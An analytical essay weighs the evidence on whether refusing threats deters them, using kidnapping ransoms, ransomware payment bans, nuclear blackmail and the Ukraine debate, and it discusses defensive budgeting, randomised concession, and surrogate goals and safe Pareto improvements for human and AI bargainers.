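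Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions encourage more kidnappings. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, among them France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The last two groups overlap heavily. They modelled the number of kidnappings in each period as varying by chance around an underlying rate, and estimated when that rate changed. Depending on the group of countries, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

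Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews this study alongside research that the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, began in the early 1970s. Jenkins calls the findings of Brandt and colleagues robust but is not persuaded that the American policy deters kidnappers. In a database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016, he found 356 kidnapped Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The two countries with the clearest policies of refusal thus had the highest totals. The number of Americans kidnapped was 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s, with no visible break after 1973.

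The older case studies give mixed evidence. In 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Kidnappers then took three more diplomats within 15 months, winning the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. This suggests that concessions encouraged kidnapping. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, whose government refused to negotiate, and by the mid-1970s they had declined in both countries as the authorities destroyed the groups responsible. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on concessions.

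In Argentina the government refused the guerrillas' demands, and they turned to companies, which paid ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An agent that counted only the demands addressed to itself would call this a success, although refusal had diverted the threat to someone else. If the water authority's refusal sends the stranger to the next valley, q₀ falls for the authority while the number of people at risk stays the same.

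### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington think tank New America, counts 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Of these, 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. New America sees no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributes most kidnappings to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

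These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many aid workers, journalists, contractors and tourists from each country were in dangerous places, and nobody has a good count of them. Comparisons based on national population give conflicting results. Britain and France have about the same population, and kidnappers took almost equal numbers of their citizens, which suggests that refusal made no difference. The United States has nearly five times as many people as France, and kidnappers took Americans about a third as often per head, which suggests that refusal made a large difference.

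Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following the same countries over time, so a permanent difference between Americans and Italians cannot explain their result. But a change that affected only some of the countries could still have produced it. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's affiliates were expanding in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. That expansion would have increased both kidnappings of Europeans and ransoms for them, even if the ransoms had not encouraged more kidnappings.

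None of the studies compares a government that always pays with one that never does. Jenkins reports a count by Brandt and colleagues in which, from 2001 to 2013, someone was known to have made concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. Before 2001, the American figure was 23.1%, partly because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Other governments, families and employers also pay for Americans, and a ransom rewards a criminal gang whoever pays it. Because the two groups differ less than their policies suggest, the comparison probably makes refusal look less effective than it would be if everyone applied it strictly and everyone knew that.

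The number of kidnappings was also small, at about eight Americans a year. Even if the underlying rate never changed, chance alone would put the count between 3 and 13 in most years, so the effect of a policy that prevented two or three kidnappings a year would be very hard to detect.

### What happens to the hostages

The evidence that refusal harms people already taken is stronger. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33% of the British ones and 25% of the Americans. Jihadists may have killed Americans partly out of hatred for the United States, which was bombing some of them. But French experience suggests that policy matters too. President Sarkozy took a harder line in 2010, after a failed rescue attempt, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after this change.

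A rough calculation can combine the two sets of findings, assuming that refusing to pay cuts kidnappings to 60% of the number under payment, which is near the stronger end of what Brandt and colleagues found. For every 100 citizens that jihadists would take from a paying country, they would take 60 from a refusing one. At the rates above, the paying country would fail to recover 19 people and the refusing country 45. Refusing is better only if the ransoms for 100 kidnappings would do more harm elsewhere than the loss of about 26 people.

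Refusing to pay ransoms might reduce threats, because the money buys weapons. New America doubts that it always buys many. Its *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that ransoms made up at most about 4% of Islamic State's income in 2014. But Islamic State also had income from oil and taxes, and Jenkins describes ransoms as a principal source of money for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen. The calculation also attributes the whole difference in the hostages' fates to policy, which is certainly too much.

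### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money to return it or keep it secret. It offers far more cases than kidnapping, and victims have been paying less and less often. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites an estimate by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis that about 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low. Total payments fell by 8% to roughly $820 million, while gangs claimed about 50% more attacks.

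The trend has continued in 2026. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security firm GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter, and just under 21% of these clients paid, against 50% a year earlier. Only about six clients paid, so the percentage is unreliable. The average payment, however, rose from $240,000 to $321,000. GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims worldwide in the same quarter. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives a separate count by the website Comparitech of 2,627 claimed attacks, also a record.

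The rise in claimed attacks in 2025, when takings per claimed attack fell by nearly 40%, doesn't show that refusal fails to deter. First, most such counts come from websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs mainly name those who have refused to pay. If the share of victims who pay fell from 50% to 28%, the number of names would rise by 44% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Second, attacks have become cheaper. Trent describes a trade in which criminals buy access to a company's network from one specialist and rent the software from another, so an attack can be worth making at a much lower rate of payment than before. There might have been even more attacks if fewer victims had refused, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

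The figures don't give q₀/q₁ in any case, because ransomware gangs seldom know whether a target will pay. A company that privately decides never to pay gets no protection from that decision. It bears the whole loss from refusing, while any benefit from making ransomware slightly less profitable is shared by all potential victims.

Gangs seem to notice what a class of victims will pay for. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows CL0P, a gang that steals data from many organisations at once through a flaw in software they all use. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, estimates that close to 25% paid after CL0P's first such campaign in 2021, which probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars. It thinks these campaigns have since become much less effective, but CL0P still ran a fifth in late 2025.

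Paying a thief who threatens to publish stolen data may also achieve nothing, because the thief can keep a copy. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) argues this from a recent leak. In the terms used earlier, s/p is close to 1 for such threats, so refusing is the better policy even if it deters nobody.

### Laws that forbid payment

The policy view recommends a legal ban as the form of commitment, and governments have tried it. In March 1991 Italy passed a law requiring magistrates to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives, which had been left to each magistrate's discretion. By the mid-1990s kidnapping for ransom had nearly disappeared there. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, give several reasons not to credit the law. Most of the fall came before it, since kidnappers took an average of 46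 people a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Ransom payments very probably continued after 1991, some of them from secret state funds. Barbieri and Mete give more weight to political pressure, harsher prison terms and armed police operations, and also cite the growing drugs trade.

One of their cases also shows why the families were desperate and why paying might not help. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded two billion more. A magistrate froze the family's accounts, although the law did not yet require it. Casella freed himself after two years.

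Two American states have banned payment by public bodies hit by ransomware. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* forbids state agencies and local governments to pay, or even communicate with, an attacker who has encrypted their data and offers to decrypt it, so officials cannot stall for time or try to learn what the attacker has. They must instead consult the state's technology department. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that a state task force will typically travel to the site to help. Florida followed with its own ban in July 2022, after several of its cities had paid six-figure ransoms. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat* describes the effect of these bans on attacks as not yet known.

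Four years later, no one appears to have shown that attacks on public bodies fell in either state. A proper test would compare cities and schools there with similar ones in neighbouring states, before and after the bans. Each state has few publicly known attacks in a year, and national numbers have varied so much that a small effect of the bans would be easy to miss.

On 3 December 2026, British ministers said they would ban ransomware payments by the whole public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will go into the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. The same plan would require medium and large organisations to report attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes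 that the government no longer mentions an earlier proposal to make other victims notify officials before paying, so that officials could block some payments.

Martin also raises what may be the plan's main weakness, which is that the government will tell infrastructure operators privately that the ban covers them but will not publish a list. The government did not answer the question of how a ban can deter criminals who do not know which victims it covers. As with the householder and the robber, a commitment deters only people who know about it. Criminals can recognise a hospital or a council, so the ban may protect those if criminals choose their targets, but many experts think they mostly attack whoever has weak security. An infrastructure company secretly on the list would have the disadvantages of a refusal policy and very little of the deterrence.

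### Nuclear threats

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs make many small threats, but a rule that gives catastrophe extra weight is most vulnerable to rare, enormous ones. The closest real examples of those are threats by states with nuclear weapons.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats from other states about a third of the time. After adjusting for other differences, including which disputes led to threats, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to get their way. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing what is in dispute, and that using one to punish a refusal would harm the attacker's own interests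 too much for the threat to be believable.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal the same year, reached a conclusion more favourable to the threatener. Across 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Kroenig looked only at confrontations between nuclear states and asked who prevailed, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at explicit demands by any state and asked whether the target complied. Deciding who won is also difficult. In 1962, for example, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but President Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

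A weak state may also give way to a nuclear neighbour before the neighbour says anything, and lists of threats leave out such concessions. The listed threats would then be those against unusually stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but a correction can use only the cases that left some trace.

These studies measure how often targets give in, not whether those who refuse get fewer threats later, so they provide no direct evidence on q₀/q₁. They do bear on p, the chance that a threatener carries out the threat, because no state has used a nuclear weapon against anyone who refused its demands since 1945. This is only partly reassuring. If 40 targets had refused and none had suffered a nuclear attack, the record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of about 7% each time, which is an enormous risk for an authority that gives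 catastrophe extra weight.

### Russian threats and support for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned other countries not to interfere and put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but kept their own troops out. For much of the war, the United States also withheld longer-range missiles and permission to fire them into Russia, partly because it feared escalation. People still disagree about whether this was prudence or a concession.

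Those who defend the restraint argue that Russia's leaders saw the war as vital to their country and to their own survival, so they might really have used a nuclear weapon rather than lose. John Mearsheimer made this case in *Playing with Fire in Ukraine* (2022). According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), White House officials at one point in autumn 2022, with Russian forces in retreat, put the chance of nuclear use at 50%. Even a much lower chance might justify holding back some weapons, since a nuclear exchange could kill more people than the whole war had. On this account the danger was largely a hazard, because a cornered government would escalate whatever reputation the West had for resisting threats. Refusing to be intimidated would therefore not have reduced the danger.

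Their critics say that Ukraine lost lives and land with every delay, and that yielding would bring more threats. The historian Timothy Snyder argued in 2022 that concessions would teach Russia and other dictatorships that nuclear bluster works, and would persuade threatened countries to build nuclear weapons. The critics also note that Ukraine later received tanks, fighter aircraft and eventually long-range missiles, and that its army occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Russian officials had warned against many of these steps, but no nuclear attack followed.

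The defenders answer that the West took the steps slowly, and that the slowness may be why nothing happened. They may be right, but no peaceful outcome could ever refute this argument. The critics can't show that the risks were small merely by pointing out that the West survived several of them. Neither side can rely much on Sechser and Fuhrmann, who studied demands that a target change what it is doing. Russia was mostly telling other states what not to do, and Sechser and Fuhrmann allow that nuclear weapons may work better for that. The dispute is partly about p and partly about q₀/q₁, and on q₀/q₁ the critics are relying on an effect that nobody has measured for threats of this kind.

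### What the ratio seems to be

Kidnapping is the only field where the published numbers allow even a rough estimate of how much refusing reduces threats. If concessions encourage 64% to 87% more kidnappings, someone who makes none should face about 53% to 61% as many as someone who pays. The table shows this estimate alongside the cruder comparisons.

| Evidence | Comparison | Implied q₀/q₁ |
|---|---|---|
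| Brandt and colleagues, 2001–2013 | kidnappings with and without successful negotiations | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Brandt and colleagues, 1978–2013 | the same | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| New America, 2001–2016 | Britain and France, total hostages | 0.96 |
| New America, 2001–2016 | United States and France, hostages per head of population | about 0.3 |
| Ransomware | no comparison of known payers with known refusers | none |
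| Nuclear threats | success rates only | none |

Even the lowest of these figures is far above 0.1, the ratio at which refusing the stranger becomes the better policy, or 0.02 if the authority gives the disaster five times the weight. If the ratio were 0.53, the authority should refuse only when complying would lose more than about 5 lives, or about 27 with the extra weight. Anyone who says that refusing is obviously the better policy is assuming a much stronger effect than anyone has found among kidnappers.

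The estimate could easily be wrong for the dam. Many kidnappers want publicity or take whoever is nearby, so they continue even when they know that nobody will pay. A stranger who wants only money, and who must spend months preparing to attack one particular authority, should be easier to deter. The estimate also compares governments that sometimes pay with governments that sometimes refuse, which understates the difference between always paying and always refusing. On the other hand, countries that refuse differ from countries that pay in their enemies, their armies and where their citizens travel, and these differences may explain some of the apparent effect of refusal.

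An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties with software agents by giving copies of the same agent different policies and seeing which copies others choose to threaten. Existing work with language models has mostly had another purpose. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies ways to make threats against AI agents less harmful. One of its prompts instructs the model always to give in to "highly effective threats" and never to ineffective ones. The model's answers to that prompt show how well it can tell the two apart, but not how many threats it would get if everyone knew that it refused.

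There is no series of cases to count for threats on the scale of the microbiologist's plague. Refusal may still reduce such threats by the required factor of a hundred or five hundred, because few people could make them and those people would have a great deal to lose. But an authority that refused for that reason would be relying on its own view of what such people are like, which it could not learn from the records of kidnappers.

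## Reducing a threatened harm without conceding

An authority that refuses the microbiologist's demand still faces a possible plague. A heavy weight on catastrophe can affect both how much an authority spends on making the disaster less likely or less deadly and whether it does what the threatener asks. The water authority can give the stranger's flood its full weight when it decides how much to spend on guards and sirens and what level to keep the reservoir at, and still send the stranger nothing. The stranger gains nothing from guards, so hiring them doesn't attract more threatening letters, and the policy view's reason for refusing payment doesn't apply to guards.

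Protection also reduces the expected deaths from refusing, so refusal can be the better policy without cutting threats tenfold. Suppose the authority keeps the reservoir so low that a collapse would kill 15,000 people instead of 100,000. Refusing then leads to 1.5 expected deaths, compared with 1 for paying, and is the better policy if a known refuser gets less than two thirds as many letters as a known payer. The kidnapping figures for 2001 to 2013 imply a ratio of 0.53 to 0.61, which would be low enough. An authority that gives disaster five times the weight would have to reduce the toll to 3,000 for the same threshold to apply. If the toll fell to 1,000, either authority would refuse even if refusing deterred nobody.

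If the authority gives catastrophe heavy weight, a firm that sells fences, or an enemy who wants the authority to waste money, could write frightening letters to make it spend. It can avoid most of this by basing its protection budget on what someone could do to the dam, and changing that budget in response to a letter only when the letter contains evidence.

### Spending against chance and against an attacker

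Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best way to divide a limited protection budget among several sites. If the hazard strikes by chance, the money should go to the sites where it prevents the most loss. If an attacker chooses the target, the money should go towards lowering the damage at the most vulnerable site, since the attacker will strike there. Neither answer matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

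Suppose a flood would cause a loss of 100 in one town and 60 in another, and the authority has three units of money to spend. Each unit spent reduces the loss by 10 in the first town or by 20 in the second.

| Where the money goes | Loss if the first town floods | Loss if the second town floods | Expected loss if either is equally likely | Loss if an attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the second town | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
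| All on the first town | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| In proportion to the possible losses | 81.25 | 37.5 | 59.4 | 81.25 |

If storms are equally likely to hit either town, the authority should spend everything on the second, where each unit does twice as much good. If a saboteur will attack the town with more to lose, it should spend everything on the first until the two towns' possible losses are equal. With seven units to spend against the saboteur, the first four lower the first town's possible loss to 60, the same as the second's. Two of the other three should go to the first town and one to the second, which leaves a possible loss of 40 in either.

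A source-neutral authority can accept all this. In both cases it minimises expected loss and counts a life in either town the same, whatever causes the flood. Only the probabilities differ, because where the money is spent affects which town the saboteur targets but not where the storm hits.

A maximin authority would protect the first town against storms too, because it always plans as if an enemy picked the outcome. The risk-weighted authority with r(x) = x⁵ does the same when one of the two towns is certain to flood and each is equally likely to be the one. But if each town has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding, it weights both losses at about five times their probability and protects the second town, as an authority that minimises expected loss would. So for rare disasters, a graded extra weight changes how much to spend on protection more than where to spend it.

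The same contrast appears within a single site that has several layers of security. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* applies both kinds of model to schools, using data on school shootings. The defender does best to invest more in the outer layers than the inner ones when the threat is a matter of chance, but when facing an attacker should split the money so that no layer is a more attractive target than another.

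### Attackers who adjust

A saboteur also decides how hard to try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found that more defence can make an attacker put in either less effort or more. One of their illustrations uses a simple formula. If the attacker puts in effort e and the defender spends d, the probability of damage is

P = e ÷ (10 × (e + d + 1))

where the 1 stands for whatever security the target has already. Suppose success is worth u to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1. The attacker's best effort is then

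e = √(u × (d + 1) ÷ 10) − (d + 1)

or zero if this is negative. For an attacker with u = 500 and a target with no added defence, the best effort is about 6.1 and the probability of damage 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, a planner who assumes that the effort will stay the same expects the probability to fall to 3.3%. But the attacker now finds it worth putting in 12.5, and the probability falls only to 5%. Past that point further spending reduces the effort, and at 49 the attacker gives up. An attacker with u = 25 never tries harder in response to defence, and gives up once the defender spends 1.5.

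The effect of defences also depends on whether the attacker can see them. Take the attacker with u = 25 and suppose that damage would cost the defender 500. If neither side sees what the other has done, the defender spends about 1.3, the attacker makes a small effort, and the probability of damage is about 1 in 210. If the attacker can see the defender spend 1.5, there is no attack. Zhuang and Bier conclude that defenders should generally advertise their investments, because an investment, like a refusal policy, can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

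The advantage shrinks when there are many targets, because an attacker who meets a strong defence can go elsewhere. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with a single target should protect it only against attack, but if there is a second target that the attacker prefers, the defender should protect the first only against natural disaster. Zhuang and Bier therefore suspected that the US Department of Homeland Security emphasised terrorism too much relative to natural disasters, though they did not object to spending on intelligence or border security, which protect every target at once. They also show that a risk-averse defender, for whom each further loss is worse than the one before, may reasonably defend two targets even when neither would be worth defending alone.

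Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to the department's use of a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. The formula works for a hazard such as a failing sluice gate, but attackers may learn of the estimates and respond to them. They could make the ranking wrong by avoiding whatever the experts rank as most likely, or make it come true by trying whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed.

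Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two plans, such as attacks on two ports. An attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B 60%, and a success at either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, they will choose B, so the defender should protect B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. They will attack B if it would, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise attack A, with a 30% chance of success. Protecting B alone then saves 540,000 lives in expectation (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000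 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

Historical records can mislead in a similar way. In another of their examples, attacks of type B work better than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and ordinary attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. But A's overall success rate was 46% and B's only 11%, because elite attackers had nearly always chosen A. A defender who relied on the overall rates and strengthened the defences against A would push attackers towards the more effective method.

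Brown and Cox advise the defender to list all the attack probabilities consistent with what it knows, and to choose the plan with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. This is close to maximin, which made the authority pay any stranger whose threat it believed. The rule is much safer as a guide to protection, because a stranger cannot collect the money the authority spends on guarding its weakest point. Brown and Cox also recommend spending on resilience, a system's ability to keep working or recover quickly after any kind of disruption.

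### When the authority doesn't know which danger it faces

In the example of the two towns, if the authority prepares for a saboteur and the danger turns out to be a storm, its expected loss is 65 instead of the 50 it could have had. If it prepares for a storm and meets a saboteur, it loses 100 instead of 70. The second mistake adds twice as much loss, so the authority should prepare for the saboteur whenever it thinks the chance of one is more than a third.

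Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found the same asymmetry with more realistic numbers. They used estimates of potential terrorism losses in 47 American urban areas and the $675 million in federal security funding those areas received in 2004. In their model the attacker may be strategic, and strike wherever the expected damage is greatest after seeing the defences, or non-strategic, and strike each city with a fixed probability, much as the weather does. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker generally led to smaller losses than wrongly assuming a non-strategic one, even when a non-strategic attacker was considerably more likely. The result depends on their estimates and on how they model the non-strategic attacker, but it still gives the authority a reason to assume, when in doubt, that someone is choosing the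 target, at least when it decides where to build.

Sirens, evacuation routes and a lower reservoir save the same people whether sabotage or corrosion brings down a dam, so the authority can pay for them before it finds out who wrote an unsigned letter threatening it. Emergency planners call this an all-hazards approach. Zhuang and Bier point out that it does not explicitly consider how an attacker will respond and that it tends to favour emergency response over prevention.

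### Conceding some of the time

Protection seldom removes a danger entirely, so the authority must still decide how to answer the letter. It can pay some strangers and refuse others at random. Suppose the demand is worth D to the stranger, preparing the threat costs him k, and carrying it out would cost him c. The authority pays with probability a, and if it refuses, the stranger carries out the threat with probability p. On average he gains

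a × D − (1 − a) × p × c − k

which is negative, so that the threat isn't worth making, when

a < (k + pc) ÷ (D + pc)

With D = 100, k = 30 and pc = 20, the limit is 50 ÷ 120, or about 0.42. An authority that pays 41% of such demands deters this stranger, just as one that never pays does. The 80% limit for the stranger with the timer is the special case where k = 0 and pc = 4D.

The number of people the stranger threatens to kill does not appear in the formula, so he gains nothing by threatening a larger city unless that changes his own costs or gains. Conceding some of the time also reduces the expected harm when a stranger miscalculates and writes anyway. For each such letter about the dam, an authority that always refuses faces 10 expected deaths, while one that pays 41% of the time faces about 6.3, including the cost of the payments. With r(x) = x⁵, the figures are about 50 and 30.

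Paying everyone 41% of what they demand would deter threats less well than paying a random 41% of them in full. A stranger who is sure of getting 41 makes a profit of 11 after his preparations. The lottery deters him because he may be refused and then have to either back down or bear the cost of carrying out the threat.

Yudkowsky worked out a version of this idea for bargaining in a piece of fiction. One person proposes how to split $10 with another, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Someone who rejects every offer below $5 gives proposers a reason to be fair, but gets nothing from those who aren't. It is better to accept an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer half. By the same reasoning, the probability of accepting an offer of $1 should be slightly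 below 5/9.

Supporters of the idea extend it to threats. Suppose two drivers approach each other head-on, and each loses 100 if they crash. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. They might agree that it is fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight on, supporters say the other should swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2, so the commitment was a mistake, yet the two crash only 3% of the time. Even that would be hard to accept for an agent with r(x) = x⁵, who gives a 3% chance of disaster a weight of about 14%.

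### Where partial concession fails

To choose a, the probability of paying, the authority has to know a good deal about the stranger. If preparing the threat costs him 5 instead of 30, the limit on a falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and an authority that pays 41% of the time gives him an expected profit of about 24. Supporters of the method advise choosing a probability low enough to be sure the threat is unprofitable, and never conceding if one knows nothing about the other side's gains and costs. For an anonymous letter, this amounts to complete refusal. The advice also assumes that one can already tell a threat from a natural hazard. Otherwise, a driver who sees a boulder rolling toward him would have to refuse to swerve, because he knows nothing about any gains and costs on the other side.

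For a bluffer, k is the price of a stamp and p is zero, so the limit on a is close to zero. An authority that paid 1% of demands for 100 would pay an average of 1 per letter, and most of the letters it received would come from bluffers. It could limit its replies to letters with hard-to-get proof, such as the photograph from inside the control room. That raises k for everyone who gets a reply, but it also gives people who would only have bluffed a reason to break in. A better way to raise k is to make the dam harder to attack. If guards raise k from 30 to 60, the limit on a rises from 0.42 to 0.67, so a well-protected authority can concede more often without exceeding the limit.

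Some threateners would enjoy causing the harm, which makes c negative. If pc is −20, the limit falls to 10 ÷ 80, or 0.125. If the expected pleasure is greater than the cost of preparation, no value of a deters them, and neither does complete refusal. They are then like the gang that would wreck the pumps for fun, and the authority has to ask whether they would stop once it had paid.

Following the lottery's result is also difficult. When the draw comes up "refuse", the official who received the threat has the same reason to give in as any other official with a refusal policy, and the people below the dam will ask why the draw went against them and not the next valley. The draw probably has to be public, since a stranger who sees only one payment cannot tell a 41% policy from a policy of always paying.

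Zhuang and Bier mention, as an idea for future work, another kind of concession in which the defender pays an attacker a "rent" for giving up attacks. The attacker would have to hand over weapons or other means of attack, so that impostors could not claim the money. The water authority would then no longer need to worry that a stranger might take the payment and destroy the dam anyway. But the scheme rewards people for acquiring explosives, which is a large drawback if others can acquire them too.

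### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Another proposal is meant to make the threatened act harmless while leaving the number of threats and payments roughly unchanged. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore adds a surrogate goal, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and she cares about it intensely. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead, and Alice responds as she would have to a death threat. She may still hand over money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, nobody dies.

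The water authority might use an empty dam that nobody lives below. It would announce that it considers the destruction of this dam as bad as the destruction of the real one, and would respond to threats against either in the same way. Suppose it gets four letters a year like the stranger's and refuses two, which leads to 20 expected deaths a year. If all four strangers threaten the empty dam instead, the authority pays out as much as before and the expected deaths fall to zero. The change helps only when the authority refuses or a stranger breaks a promise, so an authority that always paid and dealt only with strangers who kept their word would gain nothing.

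The authority must keep taking threats to the empty dam seriously, which is difficult because refusing them does no real harm. If it refuses them all, strangers will notice and go back to threatening the real dam. A human official could hardly pay a large sum to save a useless wall. Baumann agrees that people would find it hard to change their goals deliberately, although he wonders whether the fury some people feel when others burn flags or holy books works a little like a surrogate goal. He thinks the method suits advanced AI systems better, because their designers could give them the goal from the start and other systems might be able to verify it.

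A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other choices unchanged, which is difficult for a source-neutral agent. If the authority counts the loss of the empty dam as 100,000 deaths whatever the cause, it must also spend heavily to protect the empty dam from corrosion. Baumann suggests two solutions. The agent can care about the surrogate only when someone threatens it, which requires the agent to recognise threats, or it can choose a surrogate that never occurs naturally, such as the sphere. The second solution suits a source-neutral agent, which can still treat all causes alike because only a threatener would make a platinum sphere of that size.

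A surrogate goal can be hard to make credible without affecting the person's other choices, as Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People judge what others care about mainly by watching what they do. Alice avoids dangerous roads and sees doctors, so Bob can tell that she wants to live. She never does anything about platinum spheres, so he has little reason to believe that she minds them. She could waste some money on preventing spheres to convince him, but then the goal would interfere with her other choices.

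The surrogate must also be about as easy to threaten as the real target. The sphere would need almost 900 kg of platinum, which is beyond most extortionists, so Bob may find it simpler to threaten Alice's life. A surrogate that is too easy to threaten attracts extra threats. The stranger with the timer would threaten the real dam only if he expected the authority to pay more than 80% of the time. If the sentence for blowing up an empty dam is only as bad for him as the payment is good, he will threaten the empty dam whenever he expects the authority to pay more than half the time. He would therefore threaten an authority that he expects to pay 60% of the time only if it has a surrogate. Baumann adds that the threatener may know something the target does not, such as an easy way into the real dam. The target can allow for this by making the surrogate a little more attractive to threaten, but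 this leads to more extortion.

A threatener might also raise the stakes by threatening both dams at once. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate with no upper limit, so that the threatener can threaten to make a larger sphere instead of threatening Alice's life. An agent that gives catastrophe extra weight would have to give the larger sphere the same extra weight.

Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not keep it. Once Alice truly cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or to get rid of it. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new goals. He adds that an agent that chooses among policies would not need to change its goals, since it could adopt a policy of responding to threats against spheres as though it cared about spheres.

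### Why a threatener might go along with it

Refusal policies leave threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to resist or punish such policies. Surrogate goals are meant to leave threateners as well off as before. They belong to a wider class of changes called safe Pareto improvements, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, define as changes to a game that make all the players better off with certainty. Proving that a change has this property requires an assumption about how people play, such as that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. If the stranger and the authority treat the empty dam exactly as they would have treated the real one, each letter leads to the same payment or refusal as before, but without the flood. This can be shown without working out how often the authority would have paid.

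Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask which of these improvements the players could achieve through promises that anyone can check by watching the game. The simplest method is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. The stranger might promise never to touch the real dam, and everyone would know if he broke his word, but too late to prevent the flood. In a second method, the players promise to act in certain ways depending on the result of a "token game", in which they only announce their moves. In a third, the players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, and they promise to act on that basis.

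*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines whether agents with definite beliefs about each other would adopt such improvements. It considers AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings, with bargaining over matters such as nuclear proliferation in mind. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni argues that these improvements can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. But he warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might commit early to strategies that rule the improvements out.

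### A test with language models

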